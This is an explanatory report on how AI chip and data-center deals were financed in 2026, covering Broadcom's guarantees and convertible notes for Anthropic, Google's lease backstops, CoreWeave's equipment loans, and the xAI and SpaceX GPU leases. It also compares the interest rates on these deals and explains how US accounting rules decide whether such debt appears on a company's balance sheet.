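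The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the lenders have not mentioned any of this in their public comments. But some of the terms changed in a way that fits the Journal's account. In August, TNW reported that Broadcom would guarantee only a portion of the senior debt. By October, Broadcom's support matched the whole first-lien amount.

The smaller size of the final deal is weaker evidence. The August talks covered up to $70 billion of senior debt and about $30 billion of junior debt, with Apollo among the possible lenders. But that money was for Anthropic "and other companies" and might have come in stages, so the October vehicle may be only the first part.

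The banks also had reason to worry about interest rates. They have already agreed to cap the loan's rate, and they plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds to investors, perhaps as early as the first quarter of 2027, to reduce their exposure to the loans. If market rates rise well above the cap before the sale, the banks will have to sell at a loss or keep the debt. This risk makes the Journal's account plausible, but it does not show how close any bank came to leaving.

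Lenders may also have had the June deal in mind. The Journal reported that Apollo had still not passed all of that debt on to other investors, while Apollo said it had finished. Quartz reported that others took about half of the debt, which is consistent with either account because Apollo may always have intended to keep the rest.

In August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI labs' computing. The October deal partly supports that view, because it raised the money and the share without Broadcom's support rose from 13% to about 30%. But the banks lent only against Broadcom's promise, and Blackstone committed to only about half of the junior debt. The price and terms of such financing can worsen considerably before it becomes unavailable.

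### A promise from the seller

Broadcom sells the chips, and its backstop protects lenders by requiring it to pay if another company defaults. Meta's guarantee in Louisiana instead protects lenders if Meta chooses to leave the buildings it uses.

Meta both pays the rent and provides the guarantee, so lenders would lose both if it went bankrupt. Broadcom's backstop adds a second company with its own income, so it can raise the debt's rating above what Anthropic could support alone.

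Meta also has more control than Broadcom over whether it pays. It can compare the cost of leaving with another four years' rent, and stay if staying is cheaper. Broadcom cannot keep Anthropic solvent, and can only limit the damage from an insolvency by taking over the lease or arranging a sale.

But Broadcom has some influence over what the racks are worth. It is helping Google develop the next generations of TPUs, and each better chip will tend to lower the price of the chips it has guaranteed. If Broadcom held back new chips to protect the old ones, it would lose sales to Nvidia. A user such as Meta has no comparable conflict over the value of a building.

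Critics call arrangements like Broadcom's circular financing because the company that sells the chips also helps its customer pay for them. In the June and October vehicles, outside lenders supply nearly all the cash and Broadcom pays only after a default, so the financing is less circular than the term suggests. The criticism is stronger with regard to risk, because Broadcom reports a sale when it delivers the chips but may still have to pay if the customer defaults.

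### Google's support for data-center leases

Google has made a similar promise for the buildings that house the chips. The racks from the June vehicle are going to sites run by Fluidstack, which provides data-center capacity to AI labs. Epoch AI identifies five Fluidstack sites for Anthropic, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment and about $15.2 billion of project debt. The debt is about $10.6 million per megawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark for a data center without its chips.

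At each site a separate project company borrows the money, builds the data center and leases it to Fluidstack. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and Fluidstack pays the rent that services the debt. Google promises to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent, on terms that vary between sites. This guarantee does not directly cover Anthropic's payments to Fluidstack.

At the Lake Mariner site, for example, the developer, TeraWulf, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% through its project companies for 378 megawatts of capacity. Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination sum that goes toward the debt.

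Google's support for each lease starts only when that lease does. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has promised to fund the completion of the buildings. Meta's own promises give the Louisiana lenders stronger protection during construction.

This may help explain why lenders charged 7.75% at Lake Mariner but 5.75% on the A2 notes, even though a large technology company backs each debt. Epoch AI suggests that the Lake Mariner rate reflects possible delays and the limits on Google's promise. A strong guarantor evidently does not secure a low rate if the guarantee leaves important risks uncovered. The comparison is rough, though, because the debts differ in other ways, including the length of the leases behind them.

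Google and Broadcom both gain from each additional TPU that customers use. Broadcom's return comes mainly from selling chips. Google also received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for its support at Lake Mariner, so it could profit if TeraWulf does well.

The two guarantees also depend on each other in practice. If Anthropic stopped paying both Fluidstack and the chip vehicle, lenders might call on Google and Broadcom at the same time. Broadcom could take over the lease on the racks, but the racks would earn nothing without a powered building. If Google had taken over Fluidstack's lease, Broadcom would have to get Google's agreement to keep the racks running there or move them elsewhere.

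## Broadcom's loan to Anthropic, and how it differs from a vehicle

Broadcom's guarantees require it to pay other lenders' losses if Anthropic defaults. Under a separate contract, Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward the rent on TPUs. Anthropic will owe the money directly to Broadcom or to a financing partner that Broadcom names.

The contract, a note purchase agreement, took effect on 31 March 2026. Anthropic published it in October, with many details blacked out, as an exhibit to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its first public sale of shares. The credit would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of TPU capacity.

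### Notes in place of rent

Anthropic will receive no cash from this loan. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the notes can cover only the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease. When a fee is due, Anthropic can pay part of it with a note, which is a written promise to pay later.

If Anthropic owed the $125.2 billion in equal installments over 20 quarters, its rent would be about $6.3 billion a quarter. If the $42 billion were also spread evenly, Anthropic would pay about $4.2 billion of that in cash and give Broadcom a note for the other $2.1 billion. Broadcom would supply the same equipment but wait for a third of the rent.

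This is supplier lending, or vendor financing, in which a seller gives its customer credit to buy the seller's goods. Most suppliers do this on a small scale when they allow 30 or 60 days to pay an invoice. A supplier can afford to lend to riskier customers than a bank can, because part of what it lends is its profit on the sale. Suppose Broadcom spends $600 million to supply equipment and accepts a $1 billion note as payment. If Anthropic never repays the note, Broadcom loses the $600 million it spent, whereas a bank that lent $1 billion in cash would lose all of it. But this advantage disappears if another customer would have paid cash for the same equipment.

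Supplier lending can also make a weak market look strong for a while. The supplier reports sales to customers who could not have paid without the loan, and the losses appear only when those customers fail to repay.

Press accounts often don't clearly distinguish this loan from the vehicles. SiliconANGLE, for instance, says the June vehicle provided Anthropic with $35 billion in financing to build data centers, but the vehicle was the borrower and the money was for chips.

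### What the notes cost

The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic does not pay this interest in cash. Each quarter the interest becomes part of the debt and starts to earn interest too. With yearly compounding, $1 billion of notes would grow in five years to

$1 billion × 1.09⁵ ≈ $1.54 billion.

With the quarterly compounding in the contract, the figure is slightly higher:

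$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion.

At 13%, it would be about $1.90 billion. If Anthropic issued $2.1 billion of notes at 9% at the end of every quarter for five years, it would owe about $52 billion at the end, including about $10 billion of interest. This assumes that the $42 billion limit does not count the added interest.

These terms are expensive. Investors accepted 8.5% on the June vehicle's junior notes, which Broadcom does not guarantee. Convertible notes usually pay less than ordinary debt because the right to convert has value to the holder. Timing may partly explain the terms, since Anthropic signed the contract in March, when its revenue was much smaller. Broadcom also waits longer for its money than a lender who collects interest every few months.

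### Conversion into shares

The notes could convert into Anthropic shares. In a typical convertible note, the holder chooses between repayment and a number of shares fixed by a conversion price:

shares received = amount owed / conversion price.

If Anthropic owed $1.56 billion on a note with a conversion price of $100, the holder could convert the debt into 15.6 million shares. At $150 a share, they would be worth $2.34 billion, and the holder would convert. At $60, they would be worth $0.94 billion, and the holder would prefer cash, provided Anthropic could repay it. Holding such a note would let Broadcom profit from Anthropic's success as a possible shareholder as well as a supplier.

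Anthropic redacted several of the conversion prices, so outsiders can only estimate how many shares it might have to issue. Before Anthropic's offering, KSL reported that it could value the company at $2 trillion. If $52 billion of notes converted at that valuation, Broadcom would own about 2.5% of Anthropic, or more if the conversion price were lower.

Conversion would probably give Broadcom little say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold a class of shares with almost no voting rights. Even if Broadcom received voting shares, a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders.

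### The deposit, and whether Anthropic has used the loan

In April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more in certain circumstances. Anthropic still owns the cash but cannot freely spend it. Broadcom can presumably draw on the account if Anthropic fails to pay. The deposit makes the loan less useful to Anthropic, which could otherwise have spent the cash on rent.

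There is no sign yet that Anthropic has sold any notes. It told investors that it did not expect to sell any before its share offering. The offering took place in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The first notes may still be some way off, because Anthropic can use them only to pay rent. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for TPU capacity that it expects to start using in 2027. If the $125.2 billion lease is for that capacity, Anthropic will have little rent to pay with the notes before then.

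Anthropic may never need much of the credit. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts the company's cash at $131 billion before the offering and its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. A company in that position has little reason to borrow at 9%. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, so the cash might not last if revenue fell short of expectations.

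The loan therefore looks most useful as a reserve for a bad year, though Anthropic might not be able to rely on it even then. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that certain defaults could make much of its lease payable immediately and limit its use of the loan to cover that payment.

### Loan, guarantee and vehicle compared

| | Broadcom's loan | Broadcom's guarantee | A vehicle's debt |
|---|---|---|---|
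| Who owes whom | Anthropic owes Broadcom or its financing partner | Broadcom owes the vehicle if Anthropic defaults and the racks sell for too little | The vehicle owes its lenders, and Anthropic owes the vehicle rent |
| Whose accounts show it | Anthropic's, as debt, and the noteholder's, as an asset | Broadcom's, mainly as a disclosed possible payment | The vehicle's, as debt, while Anthropic reports a lease |
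| What the creditor can seize | Probably the restricted cash, then whatever Anthropic's other creditors leave it | Nothing in particular, only a claim on Broadcom as a company | The racks and the rent due on them |

The loan belongs on Anthropic's balance sheet, because Anthropic borrows in its own name when it sells a note. The right to convert the notes can make its accounts harder to read. Mowshowitz attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion to other notes, which Anthropic had to revalue as its share price rose. If Anthropic treats the Broadcom notes the same way, a rising share price could again produce large paper losses.

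Broadcom's guarantee is much less visible. Broadcom needed only one paragraph of a quarterly report to disclose its June guarantee. When Anthropic sells a note, it owes the full amount from that day, whereas the amount Broadcom pays under a guarantee depends on a default and a sale that may never happen.

A noteholder also has weaker security than a vehicle's senior lenders. Anthropic leases the racks, so it cannot pledge them to Broadcom to secure the notes. As long as Broadcom is the lessor, it could take the racks back after a default, but only because it owns them. If a vehicle owns the racks, its lenders have the first claim on them.

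Broadcom might have the financing partner buy notes for cash. Broadcom could then collect its rent on time, while the partner waited for Anthropic to repay. The partner would bear any loss on those notes, unless Broadcom had to guarantee them to find a buyer.

### How one rent payment can involve all three

The notes cover rent that Anthropic owes to Broadcom, but Broadcom does not always remain the lessor. In June, it transferred leases to a vehicle. If the October vehicle's chips come under the $125.2 billion lease, they could account for much of it, because repaying $63 billion over five years at an assumed average rate of 7% would take about $77 billion of rent.

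Suppose a vehicle owns the racks, Broadcom guarantees the lease, and Anthropic owes $1 billion of rent for the quarter. Anthropic pays $670 million in cash and sells a note for the other $330 million. The vehicle cannot repay its lenders with Anthropic's note, so Broadcom or its financing partner has to pay the vehicle $330 million in cash. The vehicle collects its full rent and makes its debt payments as usual.

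Broadcom's exposure under the guarantee falls as Anthropic pays its rent. But if Broadcom keeps the note, it has replaced part of that exposure with a $330 million claim on Anthropic that grows by 9% a year. If Anthropic defaulted the following quarter, Broadcom could lose money on the note and still have to pay under the guarantee.

The contract may not allow this. Rijo describes the notes as covering fees owed to Broadcom and quotes a clause under which Anthropic may "in no event" draw on a note in cash. For the arrangement to work, that clause would have to permit a cash payment to the vehicle. Broadcom could also reserve the notes for equipment it leases directly to Anthropic, in which case the loan and the guarantees would cover different rent.

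Either way, Broadcom's exposure at any one time would probably be smaller than the total of the full loan and the maximum guarantees on the two vehicles, which is about $115 billion. The notes would build up over the lease, while the guarantees would shrink as Anthropic paid its rent.

### Lending to one's own customer

If Broadcom keeps the notes, the loan is more circular than the vehicles, because Broadcom both charges the rent and supplies the credit to pay it. Ehsan (2026), in *Broadcom Is Lending One of Its Biggest Customers $42 Billion*, objects that this puts Broadcom on both sides of the deal and may quietly move a borrower's risk onto Broadcom's shareholders.

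Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing amounts to "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough revenue to support it. Broadcom's business was already concentrated, as it estimates that its five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of its revenue in the quarter to 3 May. Anthropic is likely to become the largest customer of its chip design business in 2027. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Broadcom could lose both future orders and money on the notes and guarantees.

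Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Broadcom's double role as supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. Broadcom's decisions on price and hardware could also limit how much Anthropic can obtain. A higher price, for example, would bring Broadcom more rent and could lead Anthropic to borrow more from it at 9%. If Anthropic wanted to move some of its work to another supplier's chips, it would be negotiating with Broadcom, which is also its creditor. The right to convert reduces this conflict somewhat, because Broadcom's notes would be worth more if Anthropic did well.

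Competition with Nvidia helps explain why Broadcom accepts the risk. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, likens the loan to Nvidia's support for its customers, and Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom had to follow Nvidia's example. Two of the largest chip suppliers are therefore taking on their customers' credit risk at the same time.

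The companies reply that customers do want the computing. When Broadcom announced the October vehicle, Tan said the need for computing "continues to grow at an extraordinary pace". In April, Anthropic justified its new capacity by citing "extraordinary demand" from its own customers. Broadcom (2026) forecast in September that its revenue for the following quarter would be 93% higher than a year earlier.

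Anthropic's revenue from its own customers is better evidence in this argument than Broadcom's sales, because the critics object to how Broadcom finances some of those sales. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. At that quarterly rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, and the TPU lease would cost it about $25 billion of that. The loan is also small relative to Broadcom's expected sales. Spread over five years, it is $8.4 billion a year, or about 7% of the $115 billion that Broadcom projects in AI chip revenue for its 2027 financial year.

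So the demand is real, not created by Broadcom's lending. But Anthropic's total computing commitments equal about 12 years of its revenue at the third-quarter pace, and it can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly. By lending and guaranteeing, Broadcom has taken on much more of the risk that this growth slows.

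## Financing that rests on the tenant's contract or the equipment

In several of the largest chip financings of 2026, no supplier covered most of the senior debt the way Broadcom does for Anthropic's chips. The lenders had to rely on a customer's contract, the company using the chips, or the hardware. CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia chips and sells computing time on them, is the clearest comparison because it has borrowed both with and without recourse.

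### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave uses delayed-draw term loans, which the borrower draws in stages as it buys equipment. The borrower is usually a CoreWeave subsidiary that pledges its equipment and specific customer contracts.

The largest of these loans, for $8.5 billion, dates from March 2026. CoreWeave can draw about $7.5 billion at first and the remainder once the assets are running steadily. Part of the loan has a fixed interest rate of about 5.9%, and the rest floats at 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. Two agencies rated the loan investment grade, which CoreWeave calls a first for a loan backed by this kind of equipment and a customer contract. CoreWeave does not name the customer, but Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identifies it as Meta, with contracts worth at least $19 billion.

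Those contracts are worth more than twice the loan, whereas Meta's committed rent in Louisiana is less than half the debt there. But CoreWeave must also pay for power, buildings and staff out of the $19 billion, and Meta owes the money only if CoreWeave delivers the computing.

The loan is non-recourse, so the lenders can collect only from the subsidiary, apart from customary exceptions that typically cover misconduct such as fraud. If the subsidiary still owed $6 billion when its contract ended early, and the equipment sold for $4 billion, the lenders would lose $2 billion. CoreWeave would lose the subsidiary but owe nothing more. If CoreWeave had guaranteed the loan, the lenders could claim the $2 billion from it alongside its other unsecured creditors. At a recovery of 40 cents on the dollar, they would get $0.8 billion.

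According to *CoreWeave*, a newsletter analysis of the company's filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company has at least partly guaranteed its other loans of this type. One, for $3.1 billion, finances equipment for two large customers without investment-grade ratings. CoreWeave pays 4.5 percentage points above SOFR on it, twice the margin on the Meta-linked loan. Another, for $2.6 billion, closed in August. The lenders' law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), says this loan widens the range of customer contracts that can support such financing. The loan covers only 70% of the cost of the chips and has an even higher interest rate.

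CoreWeave pays more on the loans it guarantees, even though recourse should make a loan cheaper. Lenders probably ask for its guarantee when the customer is weak, and the guarantee does not make up for the lack of a contract with Meta. The customer also affects how much CoreWeave can borrow. Under an older loan, it can borrow 90% against one class of contracts and 75% against another. Press reports identify the customers as Microsoft and OpenAI, respectively.

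### The risk that CoreWeave fails to deliver

CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as "take-or-pay", meaning that customers owe the money whether or not they use the capacity. But CoreWeave first has to make the capacity available. If events outside its control delay an order for 30 days, OpenAI can cancel it and recover any prepayment for services it has not received. Meta's contract also provides for refunds after a long delay. The lenders behind the $8.5 billion loan therefore depend on CoreWeave's performance even though they have almost no claim on CoreWeave itself.

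The lenders protect themselves partly with a **cash trap**. If CoreWeave goes bankrupt, or breaches the customer contract badly enough for the customer to end it, the subsidiary must keep its cash for the lenders instead of passing any to CoreWeave. This preserves the money still coming in, but does not replace the payments lost if the customer leaves.

Customer contracts can also end before the loan they support is repaid. Schmedders points out that one CoreWeave loan runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. This is probably the August loan, which CoreWeave designed for shorter contracts. For those two years, the lenders will depend on CoreWeave finding new customers or honoring its guarantee.

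By late November, CoreWeave had disclosed no cash trap, refund or terminated contract. But in the third quarter it moved $1.9 billion of customers' prepayments out of deferred revenue "as contracts became cancellable", which is a reason to treat its 98% figure with some caution.

### What became of xAI's chip vehicle

In October 2025, press reports described a plan to raise about $20 billion for a vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The investment firm Valor Equity Partners would manage the vehicle through its fund Valor Compute Infrastructure. Crypto.news' *SpaceX related party maze puts Valor and Musk in creditors spotlight*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the plan combined about $7.5 billion of equity with up to $12.5 billion of debt. Longport, a financial news service, reported that xAI could buy the chips when the lease ended and that most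 of the risk would pass to Valor.

The planned equity was more than a third of the total, compared with under 3% in the first Broadcom vehicle. Lenders without a strong guarantor wanted a much larger equity cushion.

Valor carried out the plan in stages. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, found three leases in the prospectus of SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. An xAI subsidiary signed the leases in October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026, committing it to pay nearly $20 billion in total rent over their terms. This rent is separate from the $20 billion that the original plan was meant to raise.

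The terms of one stage are public. In January, Apollo (2026) announced that its funds would lead $3.5 billion of financing for a $5.4 billion purchase of chips and related equipment. According to Apollo's investor summary, *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a new vehicle buys the chips directly from the manufacturer and leases them out for five years. The debt pays 7.375% interest, and equity investors led by Valor provide the other $1.9 billion, or 35% of the price.

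SpaceX now guarantees the rent, so the lenders have indirect recourse to SpaceX. Roytburg takes the guarantee as a sign that xAI could not get such financing on its own credit, and notes that xAI had been paying 12.5% on other secured debt. But Apollo announced its loan almost four weeks before SpaceX acquired xAI, so Apollo was apparently willing to rely on xAI's rent, the chips and the large equity cushion. It may also have expected the merger. The vehicle issued the debt only in February, and Apollo credits SpaceX's guarantee with supporting the debt's investment-grade rating.

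SpaceX, the tenant, treats the leases as borrowing because of the accounting rules for a sale and leaseback, so the vehicle did not keep the debt out of SpaceX's accounts. SpaceX reported that at the end of 2025 it owed about $4.5 billion in debt and finance leases to a related party, presumably Valor. Cape Fear Advisors puts the Valor debt at $12.9 billion in its November analysis.

Valor counts as a related party because its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, told Roytburg that SpaceX had not promised investors the terms matched those an unrelated party would get. If the rent is too high, Valor's investors gain at the expense of SpaceX's other shareholders. The 7.375% rate is better evidence of what the market would accept, because Apollo had no such tie to SpaceX.

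### SpaceX's $51.3 billion lease

SpaceX signed a much larger lease on 1 December 2026. An entity managed by Apollo will buy up to $51.3 billion of chips and related equipment and rent them to SpaceX. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) sets out the terms, which SpaceX disclosed three days later. SpaceX pays 15% of the price of each batch before the lessor buys it, or about $7.7 billion in all. The lessor finances the other $43.6 billion. Each quarter SpaceX repays one-nineteenth of the financed amount, plus interest at an average of about 8.28% a year.

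For a $1 billion batch, SpaceX would pay $150 million up front and the lessor would finance $850 million. If SpaceX owes interest on the unpaid balance, its first quarterly payment would be

850 / 19 + 850 × 0.0828 / 4 ≈ $62 million.

After eight payments, it would still owe about $490 million, or 49% of the original price. SpaceX's initial payment protects the lenders much as equity would, because the debt starts well below the cost of the equipment.

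Press reports have given this deal three different sizes. In October, SpaceX signed a binding commitment letter for about $40 billion of principal, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026). In November, Udinmwen's *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* (2026) put the debt at $44 billion. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) describes the December lease as larger than that. The last two figures are consistent, because the lease covers $51.3 billion of equipment and 85% of that is $43.6 billion, close to the reported debt.

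Musk announced in October, more than a month before SpaceX signed the lease, that the company had "closed" the debt. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Closed $40 Billion in GPU Debt Financing* (2026), he cited the company's investment-grade status and its revenue from rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. By his account, the lenders are relying on SpaceX as a whole, not just its AI business.

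If all the equipment were in place at once, SpaceX would owe roughly $12.5 billion in the first year, after the initial payment. Its operations generated $6.8 billion of cash in 2025. The business that includes xAI has since grown quickly, with revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but much of that may come from Anthropic, which agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. At the full fee, Anthropic would account for about half of the quarter's revenue. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

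SpaceX would still be bound by the lease if Anthropic left. Cape Fear Advisors cites reports that SpaceX must pay the rent even if the equipment fails. That obligation is firmer than Meta's under its contract with CoreWeave, although Meta is the stronger company.

### Vehicles, subsidiaries and leases on a company's own credit

A CoreWeave borrowing subsidiary exists to finance particular equipment, as an off-balance-sheet vehicle does, but CoreWeave owns the subsidiary, runs the machines and reports the debt as its own. In the Valor and SpaceX deals, by contrast, an entity managed by outside investors buys the chips and leases them to the user.

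| Financing | What it is | Lenders' recourse beyond the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Valor's vehicle for xAI's chips | A true vehicle | SpaceX, through its guarantee of the rent |
| SpaceX's $51.3 billion lease | A lease on SpaceX's own credit, from an Apollo-managed entity | SpaceX, for the rent |
| CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan | A loan to a subsidiary | None, apart from the customary exceptions |
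| CoreWeave's $3.1 billion and $2.6 billion loans | Loans to subsidiaries | CoreWeave, through its guarantee |

### Nvidia's partial supports

Nvidia supplies the chips in these deals, but its support covers much less of the risk than Broadcom's backstop does. In the Valor fund, Nvidia is only an investor and has no duty to repay the lenders. Early reports put its stake at up to $2 billion.

Nvidia has promised that until 2032, the year the Meta-linked loan matures, it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. If a customer left, CoreWeave could offer the capacity to Nvidia and use the payments toward its debt. How much this helped lenders would depend on the price and any limits in the contract. It would not help if the customer had left because CoreWeave could not get the machines running, since CoreWeave would then have no capacity to sell to Nvidia either.

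The $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore, an Indonesian borrower, shows that a promise of support may be worth less before its terms are settled. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists the loan among the deals that have yet to close or pay out. Nvidia was to support it with a similar contract for unsold capacity, but the two sides had not agreed on the terms. The banks that underwrote the loan in September missed their October target for selling it to other lenders. The missing terms may not be the only reason, as credit markets were also unsettled that month.

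In August 2026, Nvidia made its largest announcement, of financing platforms worth $500 billion, but it is unclear how much of this is binding. Four of the six named partners also belong to the group behind the SpaceX lease, but SpaceX's filings don't establish whether that lease is the platforms' first deal. Even if it is, it would make up only about a tenth of the total. The $500 billion is therefore better read as an ambition than as money lenders have committed.

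### What the interest rates show

The rates broadly follow the credit of whoever is expected to pay.

| Debt | Annual rate | Main source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's five-year notes | 5.85% | Meta |
| CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan | about 7% | Meta's contract with CoreWeave |
| Valor vehicle's debt | 7.375% | Rent guaranteed by SpaceX |
| SpaceX's lease | 8.28% | SpaceX |
| CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan | about 9% | Two weaker customers, then CoreWeave |
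| CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan | about 11% | Shorter contracts, then CoreWeave |
| Fermi's equipment loans | 12.3–16.9% | Power equipment with no committed tenant |
| CoreWeave's unsecured notes due 2031 | 17.9% | CoreWeave |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. The figures for CoreWeave's loans are effective rates, which normally include fees spread over the life of the loan. Those fees probably explain much of the difference between the 7% here and the 5.9% fixed rate on part of the Meta-linked loan. The 17.9% is what a buyer of CoreWeave's notes would have earned at their market price on 25 November, about 74 cents on the dollar.

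A fairer comparison is between the two CoreWeave loans with published margins over SOFR, both taken out in 2026. The one that relies on Meta costs 2.25 percentage points less, even though CoreWeave doesn't guarantee it. CoreWeave's next Meta-linked loan should yield 7 to 7.5%, much closer to Meta's own borrowing cost than to CoreWeave's.

The gap of more than 10 points between that loan and CoreWeave's unsecured notes overstates the value of Meta's credit. The notes are risky partly because CoreWeave has pledged its customer contracts to other lenders, who are paid first from those contracts. Every new loan of this kind leaves less for the noteholders to claim if CoreWeave fails.

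Fermi, which is developing a power and data center campus, comes closest to borrowing on equipment alone. Its only agreement with a prospective tenant is a non-binding letter of intent. Its lenders charge at least 12.3%, even though they hold claims on turbines and other power equipment, which should age more slowly than chips.

Rates also depend on when a company borrows. SpaceX stands behind both the Valor vehicle's rent and the December lease, but the rate rose by about 0.9 points between February and December. Talks on the December deal had reopened in October because of volatile credit markets, according to reports collected in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). The December deal was also about 12 times as large as Valor's, and its 15% initial payment gave lenders less protection than the 35% equity in Valor's vehicle. Musk described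 most of the new debt as "callable", meaning that SpaceX can repay it early, and lenders usually charge for that right.

Interest rates also depend on the type of loan. In March 2026, SpaceX was paying 4.58% on a bridge loan, a short-term loan that lasts until a company arranges longer financing, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Lenders have also grown more familiar with chips as security. CoreWeave's first chip-backed loan, from July 2023, has an effective rate of 15%, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel puts the average rate on a $7.5 billion loan from 2024 at about 11%. Part of the fall since 2023 reflects stronger customers, so the 2023 rate is a poor guide to what lenders would charge today for the same risk.

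## What "off the balance sheet" means under accounting rules

The term "off-balance-sheet" means little unless it is clear which company's balance sheet is meant, because everything these vehicles borrow is recorded on someone's. The $27.3 billion of bonds that Beignet issued, for example, appear as debt in Beignet's accounts but not in Meta's.

Beignet's bonds may still not appear in any accounts that an ordinary shareholder is likely to read. Beignet does not have to file annual reports with the US securities regulator, and investment funds generally report the market value of their holdings instead of adding the holdings' debts to their own.

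US companies follow standards written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Under its consolidation standard, a company may have to include a vehicle's assets and debts in its own accounts. Even if it doesn't have to, it may still have to record a liability for the rent it owes or a guarantee it has given. Anthropic will probably record a very large lease liability even though it keeps the vehicles' debt out of its accounts.

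### Consolidation depends on power as well as risk

A company ordinarily consolidates a subsidiary, meaning it includes the subsidiary in its own accounts, if it holds most of the votes. Votes are a poor guide to who controls a financing vehicle, because the vehicle has little equity and its contracts settle most of the important decisions in advance. The FASB calls such a vehicle a variable interest entity and applies a different test, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* sets out. A company consolidates the vehicle if it directs the activities that matter most to the vehicle's economic performance and also bears its losses or has a right to its gains, so a company that carries most of the risk but lacks that power does not consolidate it.

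In 2003, after Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles, the FASB required the company that bore most of a vehicle's expected losses, or received most of its expected gains, to include the vehicle on its balance sheet. Companies learned to arrange those numbers to avoid this, and since 2010 the test has also required power over the vehicle. Meta's guarantee would have been a stronger reason for Meta to include the vehicle under the older rule, which gave more weight to risk.

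Meta owns 20% of the Hyperion venture and puts its own maximum loss at almost $46 billion. Because Meta is clearly exposed to losses, its case for not consolidating the venture has to be that it lacks power over the key activities. Blue Owl's funds own the other 80%. If Meta leaves, the venture will have to sell buildings or find new tenants, and those decisions could largely determine what the owners earn. But Meta manages the construction, bears most of the risk of overruns, and decides every four years whether to remain the only tenant. Whether Meta should consolidate depends on which of these activities matters most over the venture's life, and reasonable accountants could disagree about that.

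Even if Meta had to consolidate the venture, Beignet's bonds might stay out of its accounts, because Beignet appears to be Blue Owl's vehicle for holding its 80% stake in the venture. Meta would add the campus to its assets and show the 80% as a share belonging to outside owners. Whether Meta also had to consolidate Beignet would be a separate question.

Anthropic's case is simpler. Apollo sponsors the June vehicle and would take its first losses, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which cites reports of about $800 million of equity. Under the reported terms, Anthropic owes five years' rent, while Apollo and Broadcom could lose money if the racks sell for a low price after a default.

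Broadcom could lose up to $29 billion, but it has few decisions to make about the vehicle as long as Anthropic pays. If Anthropic, one of Broadcom's main customers, defaulted, Broadcom could then decide to take over the lease or have the racks sold. Companies have to reconsider consolidation when the facts change, so Broadcom might have to bring the vehicle's debt onto its own balance sheet just after the default.

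### How many years of rent count

Before 2019, US companies kept most leases off their balance sheets. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated in 2005 that listed companies had about $1.25 trillion of off-balance-sheet rent commitments. Under the current rule, a tenant records a liability for almost any lease longer than a year, and an asset for its right to use the property.

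The liability is the present value of the rent, which is what the future payments are worth today at a given interest rate. For a rent of $2.5 billion a year, paid at the end of each year and discounted at 5%, it is

liability = 2.5 × (1 − 1.05⁻ⁿ) / 0.05,

where n is the number of years counted (figures in billions of dollars):

| Years counted | Total rent | Liability at the start |
|---|---|---|
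| 4 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 20 | 16.2 |
| 12 | 30 | 22.2 |
| 16 | 40 | 27.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 31.2 |

The tenant counts the years it cannot cancel, plus any renewal period it is "reasonably certain" to choose. The FASB sets no percentage for that phrase, but accountants take it to mean a probability well above 50 percent. They look at what the tenant would lose by leaving, including the cost of moving, any penalty, and whatever it has built or installed in the property.

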